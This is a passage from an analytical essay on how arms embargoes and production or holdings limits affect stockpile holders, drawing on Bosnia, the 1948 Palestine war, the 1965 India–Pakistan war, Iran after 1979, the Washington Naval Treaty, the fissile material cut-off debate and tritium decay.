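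Lauterpacht admitted that this argument contained "some debatable links", including whether the embargo had led to the imbalance in weapons. Strictly speaking it hadn't, because the Serbs got their lead when the Yugoslav army broke up, but the embargo then made it much harder for the government to reduce that lead. He would declare only that the embargo's continuing validity had become doubtful and that the Security Council should reconsider it.

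### Why the Serbs lost ground in 1995

By the summer of 1995, the Bosnian government was getting more weapons. *Bosnia Seen as Ill Prepared for End of Arms Embargo*, published in the Los Angeles Times that August, reported that mysterious night flights were bringing in American-made rifles and that a reopened factory at Travnik was making rockets. One weapons analyst told the newspaper that the government could now arm all its soldiers, which it couldn't have done a year earlier. Cigar thought the government had built a good light infantry.

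Leakage increased the supply of heavy weapons much less. The newspaper put the government's holdings at about 45 tanks and 80 artillery pieces, against 450 and 800 for the Serbs, who still had ten times as many of each. The government's share of the tanks may have risen since 1994, but the estimates are too rough to be sure. Khalilzad's figures, which count the Bosnian Croats on the government's side in 1995, show a Serb lead in tanks of about 4:1 in 1993 and between 3:1 and 4.5:1 in 1995.

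Leakage through the embargo had helped the Bosnian government build a larger and better army by June 1995, but that army still struggled to hold ground against heavy weapons. In an offensive that month, its troops captured the road from the main Serb garrison outside Sarajevo to the Serb headquarters at Pale, but soon withdrew. A senior government commander said that the Serbs had attacked with tanks and artillery and his troops didn't have enough weapons to stay. One foreign analyst estimated that the government might have suffered up to 5,000 casualties in the offensive.

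Croatia, by contrast, managed to rearm because its long coast, many islands and two good ports made the embargo easy to evade. It spent more than $1 billion on arms in three years, mostly on the black market, and expanded its own tank factories with help from Slovenia. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that it had about 700 armoured vehicles, more than 2,000 artillery pieces and a fleet of fighter-bombers. In August 1995 its army overran most of the territory that local Serbs had held in Croatia since 1991. Croatia had also been a newcomer when the embargo began, but it was able to keep buying arms after the Bosnian government had largely been cut off.

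This also affected the war inside Bosnia, because the Bosnian government and the Croats had made peace in 1994 and formed a federation. Their armies cooperated poorly at first, but by August 1995 the Bosnian Serbs faced a second opponent with plenty of heavy weapons.

The Bosnian Serbs' equipment was also harder to use than one would expect from the number of tanks they had. Cigar stressed that tanks and artillery need fuel, and that the Bosnian Serbs got theirs from Serbia. A supplier can immobilise tanks by cutting off their fuel. This dependence was a clear weakness, but the briefing gave no figures for deliveries, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the losses of 1995.

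The Serbs were short of soldiers as well. Cigar estimated that only about 600,000 people remained in the areas they held in Bosnia, with a front some 1,600 kilometres long to defend. Desertion was common, and one Bosnian Serb general said in 1994 that 46% of the officers had already left. The Serbs therefore had difficulty manning some of the equipment they had inherited.

NATO's bombing campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, came last, after a deadly attack on a Sarajevo marketplace in late August. Cigar had argued in June that air power works best against troops and vehicles moving along roads. If an opponent attacked somewhere the Serbs had to defend, they would have to move their heavy equipment by road, where aircraft could hit it. Air power could therefore make the Serb stockpile less useful even if most of it survived.

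The order of events helps separate some of these causes. The weapons that reached the Bosnian government despite the embargo hadn't been enough to save Srebrenica in July. Croatia won its August offensive before the main NATO bombing campaign started, so the bombing can't explain that victory. Inside Bosnia the causes overlap. According to the United Nations report, the bombing and then another Croatian offensive came in the weeks before the fighting ended, and nobody can say with confidence what either would have achieved alone.

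The embargo still helped the Serbs, because it held back one opponent for more than three years. The Security Council suspended it in November 1995 as the parties reached a peace agreement, and lifted it in October 1996, according to SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Yugoslavia (FRY)*. By then the peacemakers had turned to a different kind of rule, which capped the heavy weapons each side could keep.

### Can an embargo on everyone be neutral?

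The political scientist Dominic Tierney argues that embargoes like this one aren't neutral in effect. His *Irrelevant Or Malevolent?* (2005) distinguishes partial embargoes, which target selected groups in a civil war, from impartial ones, which apply to every side. He wants the UN to reform partial embargoes and use impartial ones less. He thinks impartial embargoes mostly go unenforced, and that enforcing them can make a war worse by shaping its course in "unpredictable and immoral ways". He adds that embargoes rarely change the warring parties' political positions, and that they reward arms suppliers who break the rules.

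The case of Bosnia supports much of this. The same embargo had almost no effect on the Serbs but severely limited the Bosnian government. People who broke it also profited, because the government paid much more than open-market prices for smuggled weapons, and Croatian officials and warlords demanded a share of each shipment. If Khalilzad was right that the Serbs' military advantage made them prefer fighting, the embargo also did little to bring them to a settlement.

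The embargo's effects were partly predictable. Observers predicted in 1991 that it would help the Serbs, because they were known to control the Yugoslav army. Croatia's role was harder to foresee. It first enforced the embargo against the Bosnian government more effectively than anyone else, then used weapons it had bought despite the embargo to defeat the Serbs on its own territory.

Stricter enforcement could have worsened the imbalance or reduced it, depending on where the UN applied it. Closing the Adriatic ports would have hurt Croatia and the Bosnian government while leaving the Serb stockpile untouched. Closing the border between Serbia and Bosnia to military supplies, including fuel, would have shown how much the Bosnian Serbs still depended on outside help.

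Tierney's argument is most convincing as a warning that equal rules can have unequal effects. It doesn't establish that an impartial embargo always favours the better-armed side, and in some other wars embargoes have hurt that side more. The usual ways of evaluating embargoes can miss their effect on the balance between the two sides. SIPRI's *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, a joint review with Uppsala University of 27 embargoes imposed since 1990, examines their effects on arms flows and on the target's behaviour. An embargo could greatly reduce the total flow of weapons into a country and still leave one side far better armed, relative to its opponent, than it would otherwise have been.

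## Why did other embargoes hurt the better-equipped side more?

The Bosnian Serbs could wait out an embargo because they had a deep stockpile, used it slowly and had Serbia next door. An army with plenty of guns but hardly any shells can't do that, nor can an air force whose only supplier of spare parts has stopped selling them. In the Palestine war of 1948, the India–Pakistan war of 1965 and the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, a cutoff hurt a side that had impressive equipment but depended on outsiders to keep it working. The three cases differ in how much of the damage came from the cutoff itself.

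### Palestine, 1948

Israel declared independence on 14 May 1948, and five Arab states invaded that night. The invaders had far more heavy weapons. *1948 Arab-Israeli War* (Montenegro, 2020), a US Army staff college study, reports that Egypt and Syria had tanks, three of the five states had air forces, and all five had modern artillery, mainly from Britain. Israel had four light field guns, 16 home-made heavy mortars and 75 antitank rifles. Only about 60% of its fighters had a weapon of any kind.

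The Arab states were better equipped, but Israel had more soldiers. In *Israel and the Arab Coalition in 1948*, the historian Shlaim (2001) counts over 35,000 Israeli troops in mid-May and fewer than 25,000 Arab troops in Palestine, including irregulars. Montenegro considers only about 25,000 of the Israelis to have been combatants.

The embargo came in stages, beginning on 5 December 1947, when the United States stopped arms exports to Palestine. Britain stopped selling to the parties fighting there but kept delivering to its Arab allies under existing contracts until a United Nations embargo on all sides began on 29 May 1948. The Arab armies could therefore receive British equipment for nearly six months after the American ban, including the first two weeks of the invasion.

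The historian Amitzur Ilan argues that the Arab armies' stores of ammunition and spare parts were almost empty when the war began, according to *The Origins of the Arab-Israeli Arms Race* (1997), a review of his book in Middle East Quarterly. The embargo then cut the armies off from their usual suppliers and military advisers, and they failed to find adequate replacements. Ilan says the embargo badly hurt Israel too, but Israel imported weapons, made some at home and recruited foreign experts.

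Its main open supplier was Czechoslovakia, which sold for profit. Montenegro reproduces Ilan's list of the sales, including these items:

| Purchase | Quantity | When it became available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine guns | 6,150 | In stages from late March 1948 into 1949 |
| Rifle and machine-gun cartridges | 80 million | In the same stages |
| Messerschmitt S-199 fighters | 23 | 16 May to 31 July 1948 |
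| Spitfire fighters | 56 | 3 before the October 1948 offensive, 10 at the end of December, the rest in 1949 and 1950 |

Montenegro's version also lists 470,000 rifles, almost five for every soldier in the Israeli army at its peak of 96,441, so that figure is probably a copying error. The cartridges came to about 830 per soldier at that peak, although some arrived after the fighting had ended. Most of the Spitfires and most of the training courses for air and ground crews came too late to matter.

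The dates help separate the effect of the Arabs' low stores from that of Israel's success in evading the embargo. The invasion had stalled by 11 June, when the first truce began. Montenegro lists several reasons, including Israeli counterattacks, poor Arab intelligence and the exhaustion of Arab ammunition. The UN embargo was less than two weeks old, so it can explain only a small part of that shortage. An army with ample ammunition stores could have fought through those two weeks without new deliveries.

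Israeli smuggling had made some difference by then. The first Czech weapons arrived around the time the Haganah, the Jewish militia that became the Israeli army, launched its first organised offensive on 5 April. In June, Israel's chief arms buyer reported that the country had all the small arms it could use. Days before the truce, three newly delivered S-199 fighters helped stop an Egyptian column 30 kilometres south of Tel Aviv. Without these supplies, the Arab armies would still have run short of shells, but against an opponent with fewer rifles and no fighters.

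After the truce, evasion mattered more than the stores each side had started with. The truce lasted until 8 July, and both sides broke its ban on bringing in reinforcements. Israel had 65,000 soldiers by the middle of July, and the Arab states couldn't match its growth. Shlaim thinks Czech arms decisively shifted the military balance in Israel's favour during this period. Ilan attributes Israel's victory mainly to its success in getting around the embargo, but judged the value of the Czech arms to be "small". The two views are closer than they sound, because Israel also had its own workshops and agents buying in France, Mexico and the United States. However, they disagree about whether Israel could have won without Czechoslovakia.

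Czechoslovakia supplied Israel, but about 15% of its foreign military sales in 1948 went to Arab states. The Arab governments therefore had at least some access to the same supplier, so the embargo's rules alone don't explain why they failed to replace British deliveries. They also had problems that better supplies wouldn't have fixed. Egypt and Transjordan distrusted each other, and Shlaim notes that every Arab state kept most of its army at home.

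The embargo probably hurt the Arab side more than Israel, compared with a war without one, because Britain would otherwise have kept supplying the armies it had trained and equipped. This is uncertain because Israel could also have bought tanks and aircraft openly in a free market, perhaps in the United States, and its leaders worried about the embargo a great deal. The case does show that the Arabs' lead in tanks and guns was worth much less than their numbers would imply, because they could fire those guns for only a few weeks.

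### India and Pakistan, 1965

The United States had armed Pakistan as an ally against the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* lists 130 tanks, mostly M-48s, in an American programme for the year to mid-1963, with another 72 to follow. Washington also promised to replace lost F-86 and F-104 fighters with aircraft of the same type, so losses would not shrink Pakistan's fleet as long as that promise held.

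When India and Pakistan fought a war in August and September 1965, the United States suspended military aid to both. On 5 October, two White House advisers told President Johnson that it would be a long time before aid to either side could resume (Bundy and Komer, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, 1965). They already worried that Pakistan would turn to China for weapons.

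Pakistan was the better-equipped side only in a limited sense. Its army and air force relied largely on American equipment, but India was much bigger and had a much larger defence budget, and American intelligence agencies wrote in July 1966 that Pakistan recognised India's military superiority. The case is therefore better evidence about dependence on one supplier than about the size of a stockpile.

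India had begun to reduce its dependence on the United States a year before the war. It had expected $396 million of military equipment from American and other Western sources over three years but received only $140 million, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (1966). Indian officials said this was why they had turned to the Soviet Union in August 1964. An Indian general estimated that the $256 million shortfall roughly matched what India had since committed to spend on Soviet equipment. The general had an interest in blaming Washington, but his estimate suggests that when the cutoff came, India had already replaced much of what it would lose.

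American aid had also helped India produce its own arms. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of Defense to the Embassy in Pakistan*, this assistance had concentrated on the infantry's needs, particularly ammunition. One plant, at Ambajhari, was to make rounds for mortars, light guns and recoilless rifles. A supplier can stop ammunition deliveries at once, but it can't easily take back a factory it has helped to build.

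There is only weak evidence for the common claim that the cutoff brought Pakistan close to collapse within days. Kalyanaraman, in *The Context of the Cease-Fire Decision in the 1965 India-Pakistan War*, calls it an unverified assumption that Pakistan's ammunition and spare parts would have run out a few days after 22 September, the eve of the ceasefire. He also rejects the claim that India finished the war with twice as many tanks. A cutoff has little time to work in a war of a few weeks unless stores are as low as they were in the Arab armies of 1948.

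The effects are easier to see in the following year, when Pakistan still had its American equipment but couldn't count on American parts. Early in 1966 Washington let both countries buy "nonlethal" items again, but not weapons parts. In October the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* (1966) acknowledged that Pakistan's "past dependence on US equipment" had put its president, Ayub Khan, in a difficult position. It also discussed helping Pakistan "reactivate" equipment, which implies that some was out of use, although the telegram gives no figure.

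American officials knew how much bargaining power this gave them. They told their ambassador to explore what Ayub would offer on limiting arms purchases, improving relations with India and restricting his ties with China. If his answer was satisfactory, they were prepared to discuss cash sales of parts that Pakistan couldn't easily get from other Western countries. They had in mind a ceiling of $8 million for all spare parts. The United States therefore hoped to influence Pakistan's military policy by offering or refusing parts worth at most 1.4% of the country's $569 million defence budget that year.

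Relaxing an embargo equally can be as lopsided as imposing one equally. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United States' senior military officers, wanted to sell parts for American equipment to both India and Pakistan, but Pakistan had much more of that equipment to repair. The American embassy in New Delhi opposed the sale, warning that Indians would see parts for Pakistani fighters as help for a future attack on India. In 1967 Washington decided to consider requests for ammunition and parts from both countries case by case, while keeping its ban on grants of weapons.

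By then Pakistan was looking elsewhere for arms. According to the American intelligence estimate of July 1966, China seemed to Pakistan the only country willing to provide the types and amounts it needed, apparently at a modest cost. Pakistan's ambassador in Washington mentioned that the Soviet Union was at least willing to talk. New suppliers could rebuild Pakistan's forces over time, but Chinese tanks didn't come with parts for American ones, so the switch replaced the existing stock rather than keeping it in service.

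### Iran after 1979

Iran had to keep a large stock of complicated machines working without their maker's help through a much longer war. Under the Shah, Iran had bought one of the strongest air forces in the Middle East, almost entirely from the United States. American technicians left after the 1979 revolution, and the United States stopped supplying arms and parts that November, when Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and the war lasted until 1988.

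Any estimate of how many aircraft Iran could still fly needs a lot of caution, because a country at war has good reason to hide such numbers. A count of missing aircraft also combines those the enemy shot down with those sitting in hangars without parts. "Serviceable" is a loose term as well, because an aircraft may be able to take off with a broken radar.

Iranian mechanics kept part of the fleet flying by stripping some aircraft to repair others. Simple arithmetic shows why this works better for a large fleet than for a small one. Suppose an aircraft needs five different parts, 10% of each kind of part fail every year, and nobody can buy new ones. If mechanics never move parts between aircraft, then after three years an aircraft flies only if all five of its original parts have survived, and the chance of that is

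(0.9³)⁵ ≈ 0.21

If mechanics didn't swap parts between aircraft, a fleet of 100 would be down to about 21. But about 73 of each kind of part would still work, so mechanics who could combine them freely would have about 70 complete aircraft. An owner with only one aircraft has no others to take parts from.

Real mechanics do worse than this, partly because they break some parts while removing them. A large fleet can supply its own spare parts, but the kinds that fail fastest run out first. If 40% of one part fail each year, only about 22 of the 100 aircraft can fly after three years, however many other parts remain.

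Iran also bought some parts abroad. Israel sold it some early in the war, and in 1985 and 1986 the United States secretly sold it antitank missiles and parts for its Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, which became the Iran–Contra scandal. Iran's usable stock would presumably have shrunk faster under a complete cutoff. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union and France were selling Iraq new aircraft, so Iran was weakening relative to Iraq. Iran still fought for eight years, far longer than the Arab armies' shells had lasted in 1948, and its large stock probably helped.

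### What studies of many wars find

Three cases can show how an embargo can hurt a well-equipped side, but finding out how often it does would require comparing many wars. There are plenty to compare, because the United Nations has used arms embargoes more often than any other type of sanction (Vorrath 2024, *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny*). Most of the research is instead about whether embargoes reduce violence or shorten wars.

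The usual argument that embargoes hurt the better-equipped side more is based on the assumption that an embargo reduces the supply of weapons and violence then falls automatically. Speaking at the Wilson Center, Hogendoorn described this assumption as common. *Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* (2021) gives some support to the idea that supply matters. It finds that when a civil war ends, countries with other civil wars import more small arms, and that these imports increase battle deaths there. Weapons no longer needed in one war become cheaper for fighters in another. Fighting forces therefore seem to respond to new supplies even when they already have weapons.

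The most direct evidence on embargoes comes from *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion?* (Hultman and Peksen, 2017), which covers all internal armed conflicts in Africa from 1989 to 2005. It combines data on battle deaths with records of economic sanctions and arms embargoes, and separates threats from measures that took effect. Arms embargoes in force tended to reduce violence, while economic sanctions in force tended to increase it. Threats of either kind were associated with more violence.

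The finding about threats is the most relevant here. A side that expects to lose its supplies has a reason to fight while it still has them, just as a buyer who expects a restriction has a reason to purchase early. But governments probably threaten embargoes when they see a war getting worse, which could also explain the finding. Deaths also aren't a measure of which side gained, since an embargo could reduce fighting because both sides are running low or because one has become too weak to resist.

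Peksen (2022), in *International Sanctions against Violent Actors*, reviews this and related research and concludes that sanctions help to end civil wars only when they seriously damage a party's military capability. When they don't, the target may attack harder, hoping to beat its rivals before outsiders do something more drastic. An embargo presumably fails to weaken a party with full stores, at least at first. If so, it might provoke an offensive instead of a negotiation. American analysts feared that the Bosnian Serbs would launch an offensive if the embargo on their enemies ended.

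*Economic sanctions and the duration of civil conflicts* (Escribà-Folch, 2010) studied 87 civil wars in 63 countries between 1959 and 1999. It used logistic regression to estimate how different factors, including embargoes, changed the odds that a war ended in a given year. A total economic embargo raised the probability of a war ending by about 30 percentage points, while multilateral arms embargoes had no statistically significant effect. These results are compatible with Hultman and Peksen's, because a war can be shorter but more violent.

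Escribà-Folch then divided the 66 wars that ended in his study period into 49 military victories and 17 settlements. His estimate implies that arms embargoes reduced the odds of a victory, compared with the war continuing, by about 77%, though anything from 15% to 94% would fit the data reasonably well. Settlements looked more likely under an arms embargo, but that result just missed the usual standards of statistical significance. He warns that these estimates depend heavily on which wars are in the sample.

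Escribà-Folch suggests that embargoes may make the two sides more equal. That would fit cases like 1948, where the side with more heavy weapons lost its suppliers. If embargoes usually locked in the stronger side's advantage and that advantage was decisive, we would expect them to produce more victories. But an embargo can also cause a stalemate if it preserves a large imbalance and leaves both sides too poorly supplied for a final offensive. The UN may also choose to embargo wars that neither side was about to win.

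Embargoes can also change how the better-armed side fights. *Embargoes, weapons, and violence* (Jadoon and Early, 2024) studied arms embargoes around the world between 1989 and 2004. It found support for the idea that a government weakened by an embargo relies more on violence against civilians, and that weapons from suppliers who ignore the embargo reduce this effect. An army short of shells may still be able to terrorise villages with rifles. Judging an embargo by the drop in battle deaths could therefore overstate its benefit.

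None of these studies directly tests whether stockpiles protect their owners. Escribà-Folch accounts for the size of a country's army relative to its population, but not its weapons or ammunition. Hultman and Peksen report the effects of threats and sanctions, not of what each side had in store. Jadoon and Early look at the arms that governments received during an embargo and who supplied them, but not at the stocks they already held. A proper test would compare embargoed wars in which one side began with full stores to those in which it began with empty ones, and measure who gained. That would be difficult because armies rarely publish how many shells they have.

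### When a large stock fails to protect its holder

The count of major weapons is a poor guide to how long an army can fight without supplies. The limit comes from whichever essential item runs out first:

endurance = the smallest value of (amount in store ÷ amount used per day), across all essential items

Suppose one army has 1,000 guns and 60,000 shells, another has 200 guns and 40,000 shells, and each gun fires ten shells a day. Without resupply, the better-equipped army runs out after six days and the other after 20. The better-equipped army could also last 20 days by rationing each gun to three shells a day, but it would then fire 3,000 shells a day to its opponent's 2,000. Its 5:1 lead in guns would give it only a 1.5:1 lead in fire, the same as its lead in shells. Under a cutoff, a lead in reusable equipment shrinks towards the lead in the supplies needed to operate it.

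Full stores can delay shortages for years if the fighting is slow, as they did in Bosnia. The Arab armies had neither full stores nor a slow war. An opponent that rearms can force an army to fight more intensively and run out of shells sooner, as Israel did once its weapons arrived.

Spare parts run out more slowly than ammunition, which gives the owner time to look for another supplier. Its chance of finding one in time depends partly on how long the war lasts. In short wars, countries have tended to stay with their existing suppliers, while in long wars between states they have often switched or added new ones. Dependence is therefore most dangerous in a war long enough to exhaust the stores but too short for the army to re-equip. Pakistan's war in 1965 ended before its stores had demonstrably run out, and Iran's lasted long enough for it to find some parts elsewhere.

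Buying from several countries in advance gives an army some protection, but makes its equipment harder to maintain. An army with three kinds of tank needs three sets of parts and three kinds of training, and it can't strip one kind to repair another. A single large fleet is easier to keep running by swapping parts, but its owner depends on one supplier. Iran was in this position, with large fleets from a single supplier.

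The owner is safest if it can make the parts and ammunition itself, even if it can't build the whole machine. India's ammunition factories and the Israeli workshops of 1948 are examples. The same distinction matters for computing equipment, since a country may be able to run and repair chips it can't manufacture.

A supplier can exploit dependence without cutting off everything. In 1966 the Americans were considering limited sales of parts in return for restraint, rather than a permanent ban. Under such a deal, Pakistan might have kept its tanks running but lost some of its freedom to decide when to use them. A working stockpile doesn't make its owner independent if every repair needs the consent of a government that opposes the next war.

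## What happens when an agreement stops production or limits holdings?

An arms-limitation treaty, unlike an embargo by suppliers, needs the consent of the countries that hold the weapons, so the largest holder can bargain over the terms. It will usually prefer a production halt to a holdings limit, but it can lose heavily under a halt if its stock decays. It can also keep its lead under a holdings limit if it gets the biggest quota.

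### Battleships after the First World War

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or ordering new capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). That November the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a plan to stop them. As the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes it, nobody would build capital ships for ten years, unfinished ones would be scrapped, and the American, British and Japanese fleets would keep to a tonnage ratio of 10:10:6, usually written as 5:5:3.

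The ratio roughly matched existing naval strength, according to EBSCO. How closely it matched depends on what counts as existing. Hughes's opening figures were as follows, in thousands of tons:

| | Ships under construction or ordered, to abandon | Older ships, to scrap | Ships to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 618 | 228 | 501 |
| Britain | 172 | 411 | 604 |
| Japan | 289 | 160 | 300 |

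The last two columns together give the ships in service. Britain had 39% more tonnage in service than the United States, and Japan had 63% as much as the United States. If every ship in the first column had also entered service, the United States would have had the most tonnage, Britain 88% as much, and Japan 56% as much. The 5:5:3 ratio therefore fell between the ratio for ships already in service and the ratio that would have resulted from adding the ships in the first column.

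The United States was pulling ahead, so the stock equation implies that it had the most to lose from a halt. It also gave up the most tonnage under Hughes's plan, 846,000 tons against 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan. Most of the tonnage the United States gave up was in new ships, while most of Britain's was in old ships that the navy would soon have retired anyway. But Britain also gave up its long-standing claim to the world's largest fleet.

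Japan's loss looks bigger when measured against its plans, since it had wanted 16 modern capital ships and completed two of them as battleships. But Japan probably couldn't have afforded the rest. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that Japan would have run out of money first in a building contest. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits could help Japan because the American fleet would have to shrink too. The United States may also have given up ships it would never have finished, since Congress was already reluctant to pay for them.

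### The argument over one ship

Japanese naval planners had calculated that they needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history. Counting only finished ships gave Japan a larger share, so they had a reason to count that way. The Americans preferred to count unfinished ships too, in proportion to the work done. Japan eventually accepted 60% in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of the western Pacific. Such bases would have made it easier for the American fleet to operate near Japan.

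The remaining dispute was over the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had proposed that Britain, the United States and Japan each keep one ship of the newest type, the *Hood*, the *Maryland* and the *Nagato* respectively. He had put *Mutsu*, the *Nagato*'s sister, on the list of unfinished ships to scrap. Japan insisted that *Mutsu* was complete and refused to give it up, and by 30 November the talks were deadlocked.

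The settlement let Japan keep *Mutsu* and gave the United States and Britain concessions in return. According to *Smaller Navies*, a press report of the official statement that December, the United States would finish two battleships that were about 90% complete and scrap two older ones, the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. This would modernize the American fleet without changing the number of ships. Britain had no nearly finished ships to save, so the settlement let it build two new ones. By the Navy General Board's count, the final treaty allowed five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed, all because of the dispute over *Mutsu*.

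The United States gave up the other 13 ships it was building, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). Some were much further from completion than the two it saved. Under a rule that spares finished equipment, the work on a ship that is 90% complete can be wasted if the ship isn't finished in time.

*Washington Naval Conference (1921-22)* lists the treaty's final limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Some accounts give 500,000 and 300,000, which are close to Hughes's opening figures. In April 1922, an American naval writer estimated that Hughes's proposal would destroy over half of the three main fleets' tonnage, including ships under construction (Teaching American History, *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*).

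The treaty also let a country start building a replacement for a capital ship 17 years after the old ship was completed, and bring it into service after 20 years. With a few exceptions, including the two new British ships, no country could start building before November 1931. These rules kept the ratio stable in the long run, because without replacement the country with the oldest ships would have fallen behind as they wore out, whatever its tonnage limit.

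The limits also moved the competition to other kinds of ship. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which came under a separate limit. The treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not how many a country could build, and all three navies soon built many. A navy that gave up battleships could therefore recover some of its strength by building other ships, if it had the money and the shipyards.

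### Pakistan's objection to a production ban

The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty would forbid countries to produce more fissile material for weapons but would not limit their existing stocks. Fissile material means the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that power a nuclear explosion. The natural place to negotiate the treaty is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any one member can block a decision.

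Pakistan has for years blocked a proposed treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. In 2025 it told the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee that a ban on future production alone "would perpetuate asymmetries" and contribute nothing to disarmament. In another statement that year, it called such proposals "cost-free" for the countries that advance them.

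Pakistan is mainly worried about India. Neither country reports its stocks, so published estimates from the mid-2020s are rough. Pakistan is estimated to have about 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and half a tonne of plutonium for weapons. India is estimated to have about 0.7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and a similar amount of enriched uranium to Pakistan, though most of India's uranium is meant for submarine reactors. SIPRI estimated that India had 180 warheads and Pakistan had 170 in January 2025. The two countries' holdings are fairly close on these figures, so it isn't obvious what advantage a ban would preserve.

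India's advantage lies in another stock, several tonnes of plutonium that it has separated from the spent fuel of power reactors and keeps mostly outside international inspection. India says this plutonium is fuel for a new type of reactor. It would also work in a bomb, though it is harder to handle than weapon-grade material. The International Atomic Energy Agency cautiously assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb, so a tonne would be enough for 125. A ban on new production would let India keep this material, and perhaps turn it into warheads later, while Pakistan could no longer produce material to match it. APP's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers* reports that Pakistan's ambassador has accused India of expanding these uninspected stockpiles.

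Supporters of the treaty reasonably reply that India can also produce more than Pakistan in future. It has more reactors and a much larger economy. Since a 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules, it can also buy foreign uranium for its civilian power stations and save its own for weapons. If India is going to use its full capacity, a halt would keep Pakistan from falling further behind, which weakens Pakistan's objection. The objection is strongest if one expects Pakistan to narrow the gap without a treaty.

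They also say that Pakistan could raise the question of stocks once talks begin, because the 1995 negotiating mandate doesn't prevent it. Pakistan doubts that this would achieve anything, because once the cut-off was in force, the countries with large stocks would have what they wanted and little reason to discuss those stocks. Pakistan has instead proposed a treaty that also covers existing material.

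The phrase "cost-free" fits the biggest holders better than it fits India. The United States and Russia each have hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium and stopped making fissile material for weapons decades ago because they had more than they needed, so a ban would not require them to change what they do. But according to CISS (2026), a Pakistani institute, the American representative at the Conference pointed out in 2026 that China was the only permanent member of the Security Council without a moratorium on production, and alleged that it might reach parity with the United States in four or five years. Washington would thus gain from a ban, as the stock equation predicts for an incumbent whose rival is catching up.

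The talks were no closer to starting in 2026. The twelve countries of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, including Australia, Germany and Japan, were still submitting papers in favour of a cut-off. In 2025 Pakistan voted against a paragraph urging the Conference to bear in mind its 2009 work programme, which focused on such a treaty. In August 2026 Pakistan took over the Conference's rotating presidency for the last part of that year's session, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan takes helm at UN disarmament body* (2026). The presidency gives Pakistan some influence over the agenda, but it could already veto the treaty as an ordinary member.

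### Why the material lasts

A ban on producing fissile material favours those who already hold it, because it hardly decays. Plutonium-239, the main plutonium isotope in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so it loses roughly 0.003% a year. Uranium-235 lasts far longer.

The material can also be reused. When technicians dismantle an old warhead, they can remove the plutonium or uranium, purify it if necessary, and put it in a new one. They can also turn the uranium into reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its dismantled warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations. A country with many old warheads therefore has the raw material for many modern ones, and a production ban wouldn't stop it from making them.

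### Tritium and the shrinking arsenal

Most modern warheads also contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of the explosion. Its half-life is about 12.3 years, so the amount left after t years without production is

stock after t years = starting stock × (1/2)^(t / 12.3)

This works out to a loss of 5.5% a year, the rate The Washington Post gave in 1989. That leaves 75% after five years, 57% after ten, and 32% after 20.

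The number of warheads doesn't have to fall at the same speed. A country with spare tritium can top up its warheads from the reserve, and when the reserve runs out it can retire some warheads and move their tritium into others. The time before any warhead has to go is

years of cover = 12.3 × log₂(tritium in stock ÷ tritium needed)

After tritium production stops, a country with 50% more tritium than its warheads need can keep all of them supplied for about seven years, and a country with twice as much as it needs can do so for 12.3 years.

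Suppose one country has 10,000 warheads and no tritium reserve, while another has 2,000 warheads and enough tritium for 4,000. Both stop producing tritium. After 12.3 years, half the tritium has decayed. The first country can now supply 5,000 warheads and the second can still supply all 2,000, so the lead has fallen from 5:1 to 2.5:1. If neither had started with a reserve, they would have 5,000 and 1,000, and the lead would still be 5:1. Halting production of an ingredient that decays therefore disadvantages the side with less of it per warhead, which can easily be the side with more warheads.

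In 1988 the United States closed its tritium-producing reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina because of safety and environmental problems. That September the physicist J. Carson Mark and three colleagues suggested in the journal *Science* that the two superpowers could use the decay of tritium to force arms reductions. *The Tritium Factor*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, summarises the proposal as both sides halting production and cutting their arsenals at the rate tritium decays. Tritium decays at 5.5% a year, so both arsenals would halve in a little over 12 years. The appeal was that the warheads would lose power even if negotiators failed to agree on cuts.

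Critics objected that the United States had stopped producing tritium and the Soviet Union hadn't. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1989) warned that the American reserve would run out by that summer, and that retiring warheads to recover their tritium would amount to unilateral disarmament. Opponents of the weapons programme answered that designers could use less tritium in each warhead, and that treaties could reduce the number of warheads.

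The urgency of the tritium shortage depended on how many warheads the United States wanted to keep. Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991), at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, tried to work out when the country would have to resume production. One of their projections assumed no new tritium after 1988 and a constant stockpile of 11,975 warheads from 2000 onward.

The United States didn't start producing tritium again until 2003. A tritium stock loses 57% to decay in 15 years, and over that period the American arsenal fell by about the same proportion, from roughly 23,000 warheads to 10,000. This probably doesn't vindicate the proposal, because both sides retired thousands of warheads for political reasons after the Cold War ended, and those warheads supplied enough tritium for the rest. Decay would have forced the cuts only if the government had wanted a bigger arsenal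 and had still been unable to restart production.

### The limits agreed in Florence

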